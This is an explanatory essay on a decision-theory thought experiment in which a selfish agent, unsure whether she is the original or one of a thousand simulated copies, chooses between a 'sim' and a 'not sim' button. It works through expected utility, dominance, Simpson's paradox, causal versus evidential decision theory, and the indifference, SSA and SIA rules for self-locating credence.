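# Why a selfish agent can prefer an action that lowers each copy's payoff when simulated copies choose alike

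## The button game and the ideas needed to follow it

The button game is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. A user named pallas posted it in 2014 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality, under the title *Simulation argument meets decision theory*. (The simulation argument, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, says that if civilisations run a great many simulations of people like us, then we are probably among the simulated people.) In the game, a person stands at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates a thousand identical copies of her, and each copy seems to herself to be standing at the same computer with the same two buttons. If she presses "not sim", it creates no copies. The player knows all of this, but she must decide which button to press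 without knowing whether she is the original, whose button really starts the simulation, or one of the copies.

### Payoffs, first in utility and then in dollars

The first version of the game has payoffs in utility, a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The original receives 1 for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for pressing "not sim", while a copy receives 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. A later version uses dollar amounts ten times as large, so the arithmetic is the same.

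| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 ($10) | 0.9 ($9) |
| Each copy | 0.2 ($2) | 0.1 ($1) |

Pressing "sim" earns an agent $1 more than pressing "not sim", whether she is the original or a copy. The original gets $8 more than a copy who presses the same button.

The dollars were added in an edit to the post. The original version described identical agents, none of whom gained anything from another's utility. One commenter called this a contradiction, since agents who are alike in every respect cannot have different utility functions (the rules that assign utilities to outcomes). In the edit, pallas granted that "identical" agents with "independent" utility functions had been "a clumsy set up" that could be read as a contradiction, and switched to money. In the new version, all the players have the same desire, to end the game with as much money as possible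 for themselves, and they differ only in what they receive. Some readers doubted that even this desire makes sense for someone who has copies, and the edit did not resolve that dispute.

Money also gives the players a common scale. If utilities measure one person's preferences, there is no clear way to compare them with another person's. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Alice's 10 need not equal Bob's 10. A commenter on the game raised the same problem using an example in which the original collects paperclips and the copies save human lives. A player who doesn't know which she is has no clear way to weigh ten paperclips against two million lives. She can compare ten dollars with two dollars, provided that a dollar is worth the same to her however many she already has, and the edit includes that condition too.

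### What the game assumes

Until the payout, the copies cannot tell their situation from the original's. Each copy has every clue that the original has, so no player can follow a plan such as "press 'sim' only if I am the original". A player who then receives $10 knows whether she was the original or a copy.

The simulated computers run no simulations of their own, so a copy who presses "sim" collects her $2 but creates no more copies. The game therefore has either one player or 1,001, depending only on which button the original presses. Any copy facing the buttons exists because the original has already pressed "sim". At the end of the post, pallas adds a variation in which the simulation doesn't run until a year later, and asks whether the players can then "choose" which year it is.

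All the players choose alike because they are identical egoists in what looks to each like the same situation, so the same reasoning leads them all to the same button. Copies exist only if the original presses "sim", in which case they press it too. So no copy ever presses "not sim", and nobody ever collects the $1 in the bottom corner of the table. That is what a copy would get if she chose differently from all the others, which the game rules out, but the argument for "sim" still uses the figure.

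Finally, each player is selfish in the strict sense that she cares only about the money she herself will hold. An original who wished her copies well would find the game easy, since "sim" pays her more and also pays a thousand other people. Players earning money for a charity would find it easy too. *Treating anthropic selfish preferences as an extension of TDT*, a follow-up post from January 2015, contrasts charitable and selfish goals (TDT is timeless decision theory, a rival to the theories introduced below). Someone playing for a charity only has to find the strategy that brings it the most money, and it doesn't matter which player she is. A wish to be warm or to eat a candy bar is harder to handle, because it matters who gets the warmth or the candy. It is harder still when the agent's own action changes how many copies there are.

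### Expected payoff and dominance

The expected payoff of an act is an average of the payoffs it might bring. To find it, multiply each possible payoff by its probability given the act, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Here EU stands for expected utility, U for the utility of an outcome and A for the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should take the umbrella. If she ranks the outcomes in the same order but carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry with free hands 8, the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and she should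 leave it. Expected utility depends on both which outcome is better and how much better it is.

Dominance depends only on how the payoffs rank. One act dominates another if it pays more in every possible state. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that a state is a condition outside the agent's control that matters for what she should do. When one act dominates another, the probabilities of the states seem irrelevant.

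When one act is better in every state, the probabilities of the states can be ignored only if the states are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she therefore shouldn't study. She overlooks that studying makes her more likely to pass. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts numbers on a similar case. The student passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she didn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she didn't. Not studying is better whether she passes or fails. But the expected payoff of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2)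 = −0.6.

In the button game, the two columns would be "I am the original" and "I am a copy", and "sim" pays a dollar more in each. Much of the disagreement about the game is over whether a player may treat these columns as states in the required sense, or would be repeating the student's mistake by doing so.

### Correlated choices

Two choices are correlated, in the sense used here, when they match because the same reasoning produces both and neither causes the other. Schwarz sets an exercise about a large election in which a supporter of one candidate is deciding whether to vote. She is almost sure that the result won't come down to a single vote. She also thinks she is typical of a group, perhaps one or two per cent of the candidate's supporters, who will reach the same decision as she does for the same reasons. Staying home wouldn't cause the others to stay home, since they don't know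 what she is doing. But if she notices that her reasons are leading her to stay home, she has evidence that they will too.

In the button game, all the players make exactly the same choice, whereas the voter's choice only loosely matches those of her fellow supporters, who are a small part of the electorate.

### Self-locating credence

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Most credences are about what the world is like, such as whether it will rain. Self-locating credences are about who, where or when one is in the world.

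The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so that he could tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to see to the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) mentions a common metaphor for such ignorance, in which a person has the whole map but does not know where to put the "you are here" arrow.

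Perry could find out by looking into his cart, but a player in the button game has nothing to look into. In that respect she is more like the two gods that the philosopher David Lewis imagined, also in 1979. Lewis's gods know every fact about their world. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. The gods do know that there are two of them, while the player doesn't know how many players there are, and that number depends on which button the original presses.

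### Causal and evidential choice

The student's mistake is a mistake on any decision theory, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. Decision theorists disagree about acts that are evidence of an outcome they do not cause. On evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent supposes she has learned that she will perform a given act, works out how likely each outcome would then be, and uses those probabilities to calculate the act's expected payoff. She chooses the act with the highest expected payoff. On causal decision theory (CDT), she considers what each act would cause and gives it no credit for good outcomes that it merely indicates.

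Schwarz separates the two with a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The story is false, but suppose that someone believes it. Smoking has a value of 1 for her, and cancer has a value of −10. She thinks cancer is 80 per cent likely if she smokes and 20 per cent likely if she doesn't, because smoking would be a sign of the gene. The evidential expected payoff of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7. For not smoking it is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so on EDT she should give it up. A causal decision theorist replies that she either has the gene or doesn't, that smoking won't change this, and that she is better off by 1 in both cases if she smokes. Defenders of EDT can answer, in this particular case, that a real smoker would already feel the craving, and once she had taken it into account,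 she would learn nothing more about her genes from lighting the cigarette.

The two theories also put different conditions on arguments from dominance. A causal decision theorist accepts such an argument as long as the act has no causal influence on the states. An evidential decision theorist also requires that learning which act she performs not change her credence in the states. For example, a reluctant voter should stay home according to causal decision theory, since one vote will hardly ever decide the outcome, but she should probably vote according to evidential decision theory, since her voting would be a sign that many like-minded people are voting too.

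### Two answers

Several early readers of *Simulation argument meets decision theory* saw no puzzle in it. One observed that everybody does better by choosing "sim" and wondered whether the two labels had been switched. This reader thought the problem might have been more interesting if the copies had earned more from "not sim", because the best button would then depend on who was pressing it. Another found "sim" better for both the original and a copy, and wrote that either they had missed something or the problem wasn't interesting. Others replied that the labels were right, and that a selfish player who doesn't know whether she is the original or a copy has a reason to prefer "not sim", even though it pays everyone less.

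One reason to press "sim" is that it pays a dollar more than "not sim", whether the player is the original or a copy. But only the original can ever turn out to have pressed "not sim", and she leaves with $9, while a player who presses "sim" is very likely a copy who leaves with $2. This is the argument for pressing "not sim".

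## How an option can be better for everyone and still have the lower expected payoff

To compare the two buttons, take each in turn and suppose that everyone who plays presses it. If they all press "sim", there are 1,001 players. A player who can't tell which of them she is gives each the same credence, a rule that needs a defence of its own. She is then the original with probability 1/1001 and a copy with probability 1000/1001, so her expected payoff in utility is

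(1/1001) × 1 + (1000/1001) × 0.2 = 201/1001 ≈ 0.201

If the player chooses "not sim", there are no copies, so she is certainly the original and gets 0.9. In dollars, she expects about $2.01 from "sim" and $9 from "not sim".

The 201 in the first sum is all the players' combined payoff. "Sim" raises this total from 0.9 to 201, so the choice is easy for anyone who cares about the whole group. A selfish player gets only one share, which averages 0.201.

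### A change of weights

Each expected payoff is an average of what the original gets and what a copy gets, weighted by the probability of being each. Changing from "not sim" to "sim" adds 0.1 to both payoffs, but it also moves almost all the weight from the original's payoff to the copy's, which is 0.8 lower. Moving the weight lowers the average from 0.9 to about 0.101, and the extra 0.1 raises it to about 0.201.

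Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in every part of a population disappears or reverses in the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with medical treatment figures that E. H. Simpson used in 1951.

| | Men who recover | Women who recover | All who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 8 of 13 (62%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
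| Untreated | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treated men recover more often than the untreated men, and the treated women recover more often than the untreated women, but overall the treatment seems to make no difference. This is because men recover more often than women with or without treatment, and most of the treated patients are women while most of the untreated ones are men. If women made up 70 per cent of the treated group instead of 67.5 per cent, and each sex's recovery rates stayed the same, the treatment would look slightly harmful overall. Complete reversals also occur in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group.

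In the button game, "sim" corresponds to the treatment, the original to the men and the copies to the women. People find such reversals hard to spot. In a survey reported in the encyclopedia, only 12 per cent of university students saw that an inequality between proportions can hold in both parts of a population but not in the whole. This may partly explain why several early readers saw no puzzle in the game.

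The reversal cannot occur if each group has the same weight under both options. If men made up the same share of the treated and the untreated patients, a treatment that was better for each sex would be better overall. Likewise, "not sim" can have the higher expected payoff only if the probability of being a copy differs between the buttons.

### Is preferring "not sim" a statistical mistake?

One commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* thought that preferring "not sim" "feels rather like falling victim to Simpson's paradox", but wasn't sure. In the medical example, withholding the treatment because of the overall figures would be a mistake, since it helps both men and women and doesn't change anyone's sex. The overall rates are equal only because of who happened to take it. On this view, a player who avoids "sim" because most people who press it are copies is like a patient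 who refuses the treatment because most people who take it are women.

But some acts do change the weights. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat was going to win an election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican was. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting to find out. This follows Savage's sure-thing principle, that someone who would prefer an act on learning that an event has happened, and also on learning that it hasn't, should prefer it without knowing which is true. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's later version, the election is for mayor, the purchase would improve the Democrat's chances, and the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. He would buy after the election, whoever had won, but he has good reason not to buy before it. Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution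 of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, also holds that we should go by the overall figures when two variables are correlated because one causally influences the other.

The sure-thing principle therefore needs a restriction. Jeffrey applied it only where the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act the agent performs. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, calls this "an overkill", because it also excludes cases like the medical one, where patients of one sex may be more likely to seek treatment. He requires only that the act not *cause* the probabilities to change.

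The button game fails Jeffrey's test because the probability of being a copy is 0 given "not sim" and 0.999 given "sim". It seems to pass Pearl's test, because an original who presses "sim" creates copies but doesn't become one, and a copy's button doesn't start any simulations. So a player can still argue that "sim" is better overall because it is better in both cases if she accepts Pearl's test, but not if she accepts Jeffrey's. This disagreement is part of the wider one between causal and evidential decision theory.

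A betting game devised by the mathematician Colin Blyth, who gave Simpson's paradox its name, is closer to the button game than the medical example is. It uses a set of patient records in which treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones within each sex, but less often overall. The bettor chooses treated or untreated, someone draws records at random until a patient of that kind turns up, and she wins if that patient recovered. If she knew the patient's sex, she would rather bet on a treated patient, whichever sex it was, but since she doesn't know it, she has a better chance of winning if she bets on an untreated one.

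Blyth offered this as a counterexample to the sure-thing principle. Malinas (2001), in *Simpson's Paradox*, calls the alleged counterexamples spurious. Pearl accepts that Blyth's example refutes Savage's wording of the principle, but not Pearl's own causal version, because the bettor's choice changes the chance that the patient is a man.

When the player chooses, she is already either the original or a copy, and she doesn't know which. Pressing a button doesn't draw a person at random from those who press it. If it did, the expected payoffs would be the same, but she would be in the bettor's position and should press "not sim". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions agents who can't be sure whether their acts count as interventions in the causal sense, and notes that nobody has yet explored whether Simpson's paradox raises new difficulties for them.

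### The general condition

Let q(sim) be the probability that a player is a copy given that she presses "sim", and q(not) the probability that she is a copy given that she presses "not sim". Then

EU(sim) = 1 × (1 − q(sim)) + 0.2 × q(sim) = 1 − 0.8 × q(sim)

EU(not sim) = 0.9 × (1 − q(not)) + 0.1 × q(not) = 0.9 − 0.8 × q(not)

"Not sim" has the higher expected payoff when 0.9 − 0.8 × q(not) is greater than 1 − 0.8 × q(sim). Rearranged, the condition is

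q(sim) − q(not) > 0.1/0.8 = 1/8

The 0.1 is what a player gains by pressing "sim", whether she is the original or a copy, and the 0.8 is the difference between the original's payoff and a copy's. In dollars, these are $1 and $8, so the ratio is still 1/8.

With the probabilities used so far, the difference is 0.999, almost eight times what the condition requires, so a much weaker link between the button and being a copy would be enough. Suppose a player thinks she is 50 per cent likely to be a copy if she presses "sim" and 30 per cent likely if she presses "not sim". Her expected payoff is then 0.6 from "sim" and 0.66 from "not sim". If the second probability is 40 per cent instead, her expected payoff from "not sim" is only 0.58, and "sim" is the better choice.

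A high probability of being a copy is not enough by itself. If a player were 99.9 per cent sure she was a copy whichever button she pressed, she would expect exactly 0.1 more from "sim".

In *Newcomb's Problem*, Yaari (2013) considers acts that are dominated but have the higher expected payoff, such as studying in the exam example. Newcomb's problem is the best-known case. Yaari argues that an agent can follow the rule of avoiding dominated acts "as much as possible" and still take one when appropriate.

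### Changing the number of copies and the payoffs

Pressing "sim" has the lower expected payoff even if it creates one copy instead of a thousand. A player who presses it is then the original with probability 1/2, so her expected payoff is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, still well below 0.9.

| Copies that "sim" creates | Probability of being a copy | Expected payoff of "sim" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
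| 10 | 0.909 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.201 |

Beyond a hundred copies the number hardly matters, because the expected payoff can never fall below the 0.2 that a copy receives.

The copies' payoff for "sim" matters much more. If it is c instead of 0.2, a player in the thousand-copy game expects (1 + 1000c)/1001, which equals 0.9 when c is 0.8999. In dollars, each copy's payoff would have to rise from $2 to $8.999 before the reversal disappeared. With a single copy, the reversal disappears at $8, because the player then has an even chance of getting the original's $10. If copies earn more than 0.9 for "sim", the reversal cannot occur at any probabilities, because the worst payoff for "sim" exceeds the best payoff for "not sim".

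Raising the original's reward does much less to favour "sim", because a player who presses "sim" has only one chance in 1,001 of collecting that reward. If the copies still received $2, the original would have to receive $7,009 for "sim" before its expected payoff reached $9. If the original got only $3 for "not sim", she would give up $7 by pressing "not sim", but it would still have the higher expected payoff, $3 against about $2.01.

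A commenter who had endorsed "sim" but then had doubts asked what would happen if the copies received a horrible punishment instead of a mild reward. Suppose a copy gets −10 for "sim" and −10.1 for "not sim". "Sim" still gives the higher payoff whether the player is the original or a copy, but a player who presses it now expects about −9.99, while "not sim" gives her 0.9. The commenter argued that the copies' payoffs must matter to a player who might be one of them. Someone who presses "sim" because it dominates can answer that a copy faces the punishment whatever she does, and that pressing "sim" makes it slightly milder.

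No copy ever presses "not sim", so the copies' payoff for it has zero weight in the expected payoffs. If that payoff were a million dollars, a player would still expect $9 from "not sim" and $2.01 from "sim". The payoff is in the game only to make "sim" dominant, which any amount below the copies' payoff for "sim" would do.

### Whether the calculation is circular

A player's choice depends on the expected payoffs, which depend on how likely she is to be a copy, and that likelihood depends on her choice. She tries to work out what the computer will do, while the computer simulates copies who are trying to work out the same thing. One commenter objected that her calculation was therefore "indirectly trying to determine its own result", and asked whether this was a form of the halting problem, which is to work out, for any given program, whether it will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved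 that no program can do this for all programs.

Another commenter replied with a method that avoids the circle:

1. Assume that you press "sim". Find the probability of being a copy on that assumption, 1000/1001, and use it to find the expected payoff, 0.201.
2. Assume that you press "not sim". Find the probability of being a copy on that assumption, 0, and use it to find the expected payoff, 0.9.
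3. Press the button with the higher expected payoff.

A player who follows the three steps needs q(sim) and q(not), but she doesn't need the probability that she will press "sim". This matters because philosophers have questioned whether an agent can sensibly predict a choice that she is still making. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, examines cyclic reasoning of this kind and proposes a principle that implies limits on predicting one's own choices. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had also suggested such limits.

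She doesn't have to simulate the computer either, because the rules specify what it will do if she presses each button. The objector added that consulting an oracle, an imagined device that determines whether any ordinary program will halt, wouldn't solve the problem, because no oracle can determine whether it will itself halt. Someone else answered that finding the best action is a different task from finding the best way for the player to compute it. Anyone who has read the rules can work out the two expected payoffs in a few lines. A player who tried to calculate them by completely simulating herself might never finish, but the game doesn't require this. So the calculation isn't circular, though a causal decision theorist can still deny that its result should guide the player's choice.

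### When copies earn more from "not sim"

A player who predicts her own choice and treats the prediction as settled can still keep changing her mind. This happens in a variant that one early reader thought would be more interesting, which swaps the copies' payoffs. A copy now gets 0.1 for "sim" and 0.2 for "not sim", while the original still gets 1 and 0.9. "Sim" is now better for the original and "not sim" is better for a copy, so neither button dominates, and the player has to consider which she is.

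Suppose her probability of being a copy is q, whichever button she presses. Then "sim" is worth 1 − 0.9q to her and "not sim" is worth 0.9 − 0.7q, so "sim" is better only if q is less than 1/2. In the original game, under the same assumption, "sim" is better by 0.1 for every value of q.

The reader described how either prediction the player makes about her own choice gives her a reason to do the opposite. If she expects to press "sim", she concludes that she is almost certainly a copy, and then "not sim" looks better. If she expects to press "not sim", she concludes that she is the original, and "sim" looks better. Another commenter called this "a cool mixed strategy problem", meaning that the answer might be to choose at random with suitable odds. The odds would have to leave her exactly 50 per cent confident that she was a copy, and both buttons would then be worth 0.55 to her.

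A player who follows the three steps avoids this instability. Assuming "sim", she expects (1 + 1000 × 0.1)/1001, or about 0.101. Assuming "not sim", she expects 0.9, as before. She still presses "not sim", as in the original game, but her opponent can no longer reply that "sim" would have given her a higher payoff whoever she was.

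## What pressing a button says about whether one is a copy

A player who presses "sim" has an expected payoff of only 0.201 because she takes herself to be a copy with probability 1000/1001. That probability is the proportion of copies among all the players, whereas she wants to know whether she herself is a copy.

People often estimate their own chances from the rate in a group they belong to. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, gives the example of a smoker who knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer. As long as the other things he knows about himself have little bearing on cancer, he would put his own chance at about 1/15. A real smoker might doubt this estimate, since his age and habits probably matter, but a player in the button game has no such reason for doubt, because the original and all the copies share every clue she has.

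She still needs a rule that anyone who knows only that they belong to a group should assign equal credence to being each of its members. Thomas calls such rules relatively uncontroversial among philosophers who study self-locating credences.

### Elga's argument for indifference

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) is a well-known defence of the rule. Elga limits it to individuals who live in the same possible world (a complete way that things might be) and whose experiences are indistinguishable. Without this limit, the rule would absurdly require you to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat with exactly your present experiences. You can't rule that out, but a world in which you are such a brain is a different world from the ordinary one, so the rule doesn't apply. The rule does cover the 1,001 players who exist if the original presses "sim", but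 it doesn't settle how likely she is to press it.

Elga first argues that memory can't settle who one is. O'Leary, locked in the trunk of his car for the night, knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either, so he should be unsure of the time. Similarly, a player who remembers walking up to the computer can't conclude from this that they are the original, because every copy has the same memory.

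That makes her unsure who she is, but it doesn't show that the credences should be equal. For this, Elga describes a man named Al. Researchers duplicate him while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. Al knew the plan beforehand. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

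1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he knows the chance and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al, because the researchers make the duplicate however the coin lands.
3. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By claims 2 and 3, "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and Al". Tails has 90 per cent in total, so each tails possibility has 45 per cent. "Heads and Al" then has 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al should therefore be exactly 50 per cent confident that he is Al.

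Elga defends claim 3 with a variant in which only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. According to Elga, he has learned nothing about the toss and should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent. He should not conclude that the coin landed heads because he remembers being Al. If he did, whoever woke would always announce with relief that he was Al and had avoided the coma, even though the coin had a 90 per cent chance of landing tails.

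The same argument applies to any two of the 1,001 players, so the agent is equally likely to be any of them. Its probability of being the original is therefore 1/1001.

A sceptic can reply that the coma step is circular. Suppose Al had been 90 per cent confident of being Al, whichever way the coin landed. On waking in the coma case, he would give equal weight to "heads and Al" (0.1 × 0.9) and "tails and duplicate" (0.9 × 0.1), so his credence in heads would rise to 50 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent only if he already thinks he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Elga's argument is therefore only as convincing as the claim that waking up gives Al no evidence about the coin.

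### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that an agent should treat indistinguishable situations alike, but denies that she must therefore give each an exact, equal probability. Weatherson bases this objection on a distinction between risk and uncertainty taken from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for an exact probability that a nuclear attack will hit an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the nuclear attack is the closer comparison for an agent wondering which duplicate she is.

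A range of probabilities can represent such uncertainty instead of a single number. Al's credence that he is Al might then span 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1, and his credence that he is the duplicate would span the same range. This treats the two possibilities alike without making either 50 per cent likely.

To show how this undermines the coma step, Weatherson describes a race with six horses. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but nothing about the horses. Her credence that Mack rolled a 2 is 1/6, and she has no exact credence that horse 2 won. Then she hears a party next door and realises Mack has won. She now knows he rolled a 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and Weatherson argues that her credence about the die becomes as imprecise as her credence about the horse. When Al wakes in the coma case, he learns that the coin landed heads if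 and only if he is Al. His credence in heads may likewise become imprecise. Al has no reason to raise or lower it, but Weatherson doesn't think that is a reason to keep it at exactly 10 per cent.

Weatherson also considers an evil scientist who makes infinitely many duplicates and gives each a serial number. The person is certain to have one of these numbers, so on the standard theory of probability the probabilities should add up to 1, but indifference requires each to be zero. Weatherson takes this as good evidence against indifference but not a refutation. The difficulty doesn't arise for a thousand copies, though it does count against indifference as a general rule.

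The wider dispute over imprecise credences continues. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents always have exact credences, adapting an argument about people who accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The more recent post *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against always requiring exact credences.

### The game without indifference

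A player can reject indifference and still prefer "not sim", because her probability of being a copy only has to be more than 1/8 higher given "sim" than given "not sim". When the copies match perfectly, the probability given "not sim" is 0, so the probability given "sim" only has to exceed 1/8, rather than reach 1000/1001.

Imprecise credences often lead to the same answer. If her probability of being a copy, given "sim", ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected payoff of "sim" lies between 0.36 and 0.84, so "not sim" is better throughout. But if it ranges from 0 to 1, the expected payoff of "sim" lies between 0.2 and 1. Some probabilities then favour "sim" and others "not sim", so expected payoffs don't settle which action is better. She could fall back on dominance, which requires no credence about who she is.

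"Sim" has the higher expected payoff, 1 instead of 0.9, if the player trusts her memories and feels sure that she is the original. If all 1,001 players reason this way, one is right and collects $10, while the other thousand are wrong and collect $2 each.

Some philosophers would say that the original, at least, is entitled to her confidence. Weatherson mentions Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence depends on what she knows, and not only on how things seem to her. An original who knows that she has real hands then has evidence that she is not a simulation, while a copy with the same experiences lacks it. Someone who holds this view can reject Elga's principle altogether, but the view is of little practical help to the player, because nothing in her experience shows whether she has the better evidence.

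### Comparing worlds with different numbers of people

Indifference divides a player's credence among the people in one world, but she must also divide it between worlds, since she doesn't know whether the original pressed "sim". *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) treats such questions as part of anthropic reasoning, which deals jointly with what the world is like and which observer in it one is.

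The two main rules are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, one reasons as if one were a random observer within whichever world is actual, and having more observers does not by itself make a world more likely. Under SIA, one weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be oneself.

Suppose researchers toss a fair coin while Al sleeps. If it lands heads, they do nothing. If it lands tails, they make nine copies of him, and all ten people wake the next morning with the same experiences.

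| | Credence in heads | Credence in tails | Credence in being the original Al |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/20 = 55% |
| SIA | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/11 + 1/11 ≈ 18% |

Both rules apply indifference within the tails world, so the ten people in it are equally likely to be Al. SSA keeps the coin at even odds and divides the tails half among those ten people. SIA counts the tails world ten times because ten people in it could be Al, so each of the eleven possible people gets a probability of 1/11.

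Carlsmith argues that SIA is the better view. The most prominent objection is the "Presumptuous Philosopher" case, in which a philosopher is almost certain of a theory of the universe merely because it implies vastly more observers than its rival. Carlsmith suggests we should consider accepting this result.

If every copy in the button game chooses as the original does, both rules give the same expected payoffs. When a player supposes that she presses "sim", she can rule out every world in which the original presses "not sim". This leaves one world with 1,001 players, and weighting it makes no difference because there is no other world to weigh it against. Her probability of being a copy is therefore 1000/1001 under both rules. If she supposes that she presses "not sim", the only world left has one player, so the probability is 0 under both rules.

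The rules disagree about how likely she is to be a copy before she takes her own choice into account. If she thinks the original is equally likely to press either button, her probability of being a copy is just below 50 per cent under SSA and 99.8 per cent under SIA. In the perfect case, though, this disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between the buttons.

### When some copies choose differently

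Now suppose the match is imperfect. The original is still equally likely to press either button, but each copy independently presses "not sim" 1 per cent of the time. A player who presses "not sim" could now be a copy who made a mistake.

Under SSA, with only the players counted as observers, the probability that she is an original who presses "not sim" is 0.5. The probability that she is a copy who presses it is 0.5 × (1000/1001) × 0.01, or about 0.005. Given that she presses "not sim", the probability that she is a copy is therefore 0.005/0.505, or about 0.01. Her expected payoff from "not sim" is 0.892, still far above the 0.201 she expects from "sim".

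Under SIA, the slips matter much more. There are two possible games, one for each button the original might press. In one, she presses "not sim" and there are no copies. In the other, she presses "sim" and creates a thousand copies, and on average ten of them press "not sim". Across both games, ten of the eleven people who press "not sim" are therefore copies. A player who presses it is a copy with probability 10/11, so her expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.8 × (10/11), or about 0.173. The expected payoff of "sim" is still about 0.201, which is now the higher of the two.

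| Chance that each copy presses "not sim" | "Not sim" under SSA | "Not sim" under SIA | "Sim" under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.201 |
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.500 | 0.201 |
| 0.5% | 0.896 | 0.233 | 0.201 |
| 1% | 0.892 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| 50% | 0.634 | 0.102 | 0.202 |

The switch under SIA comes at an error rate of about 0.7 per cent, or seven slips among a thousand copies. With more copies, it comes at a lower error rate, because it depends on the total number of copies that slip.

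In the last row, each copy in effect tosses a fair coin. Under SIA, the player's choice is then no evidence about who she is, because she is a copy with probability 500/501 whichever button she presses. Pressing "sim" does better by exactly 0.1, as the dominance argument suggests. Under SSA, she still does better to press "not sim", even though the copies' choices are independent of the original's. She can be the sole player only if the original pressed "not sim", and SSA gives that world half of her credence.

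The SSA figures depend on who counts as an observer. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* uses "reference class" for the group from which a person should regard herself as a random sample. The calculation above includes only the players in this class. If the class also includes eight billion people outside the laboratory, a person is about a thousand times more likely to find herself in front of the buttons when there are 1,001 players than when there is one. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a player who presses "not sim" is then a copy with probability about 0.91, as under SIA, and "sim" is the better choice.

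The result also depends on what the original is likely to do. Even when 1 per cent of copies slip, "not sim" has the higher expected payoff under SIA if the player thinks the original is more than about 59 per cent likely to press it. She therefore has to predict the original's choice to compare the buttons, whereas in the perfect game she didn't need to predict anyone's.

Some people doubt that an evidential decision theorist should use either rule. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* responds to two objections. One is that an agent who uses such a rule will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The other is that she counts her copies twice. If she cares about what all of them earn, she gives a world with many copies extra weight when she forms her credences and again when she adds up the payoffs. A selfish player avoids the second count because she adds up only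 her own money.

### If the simulation runs a year later

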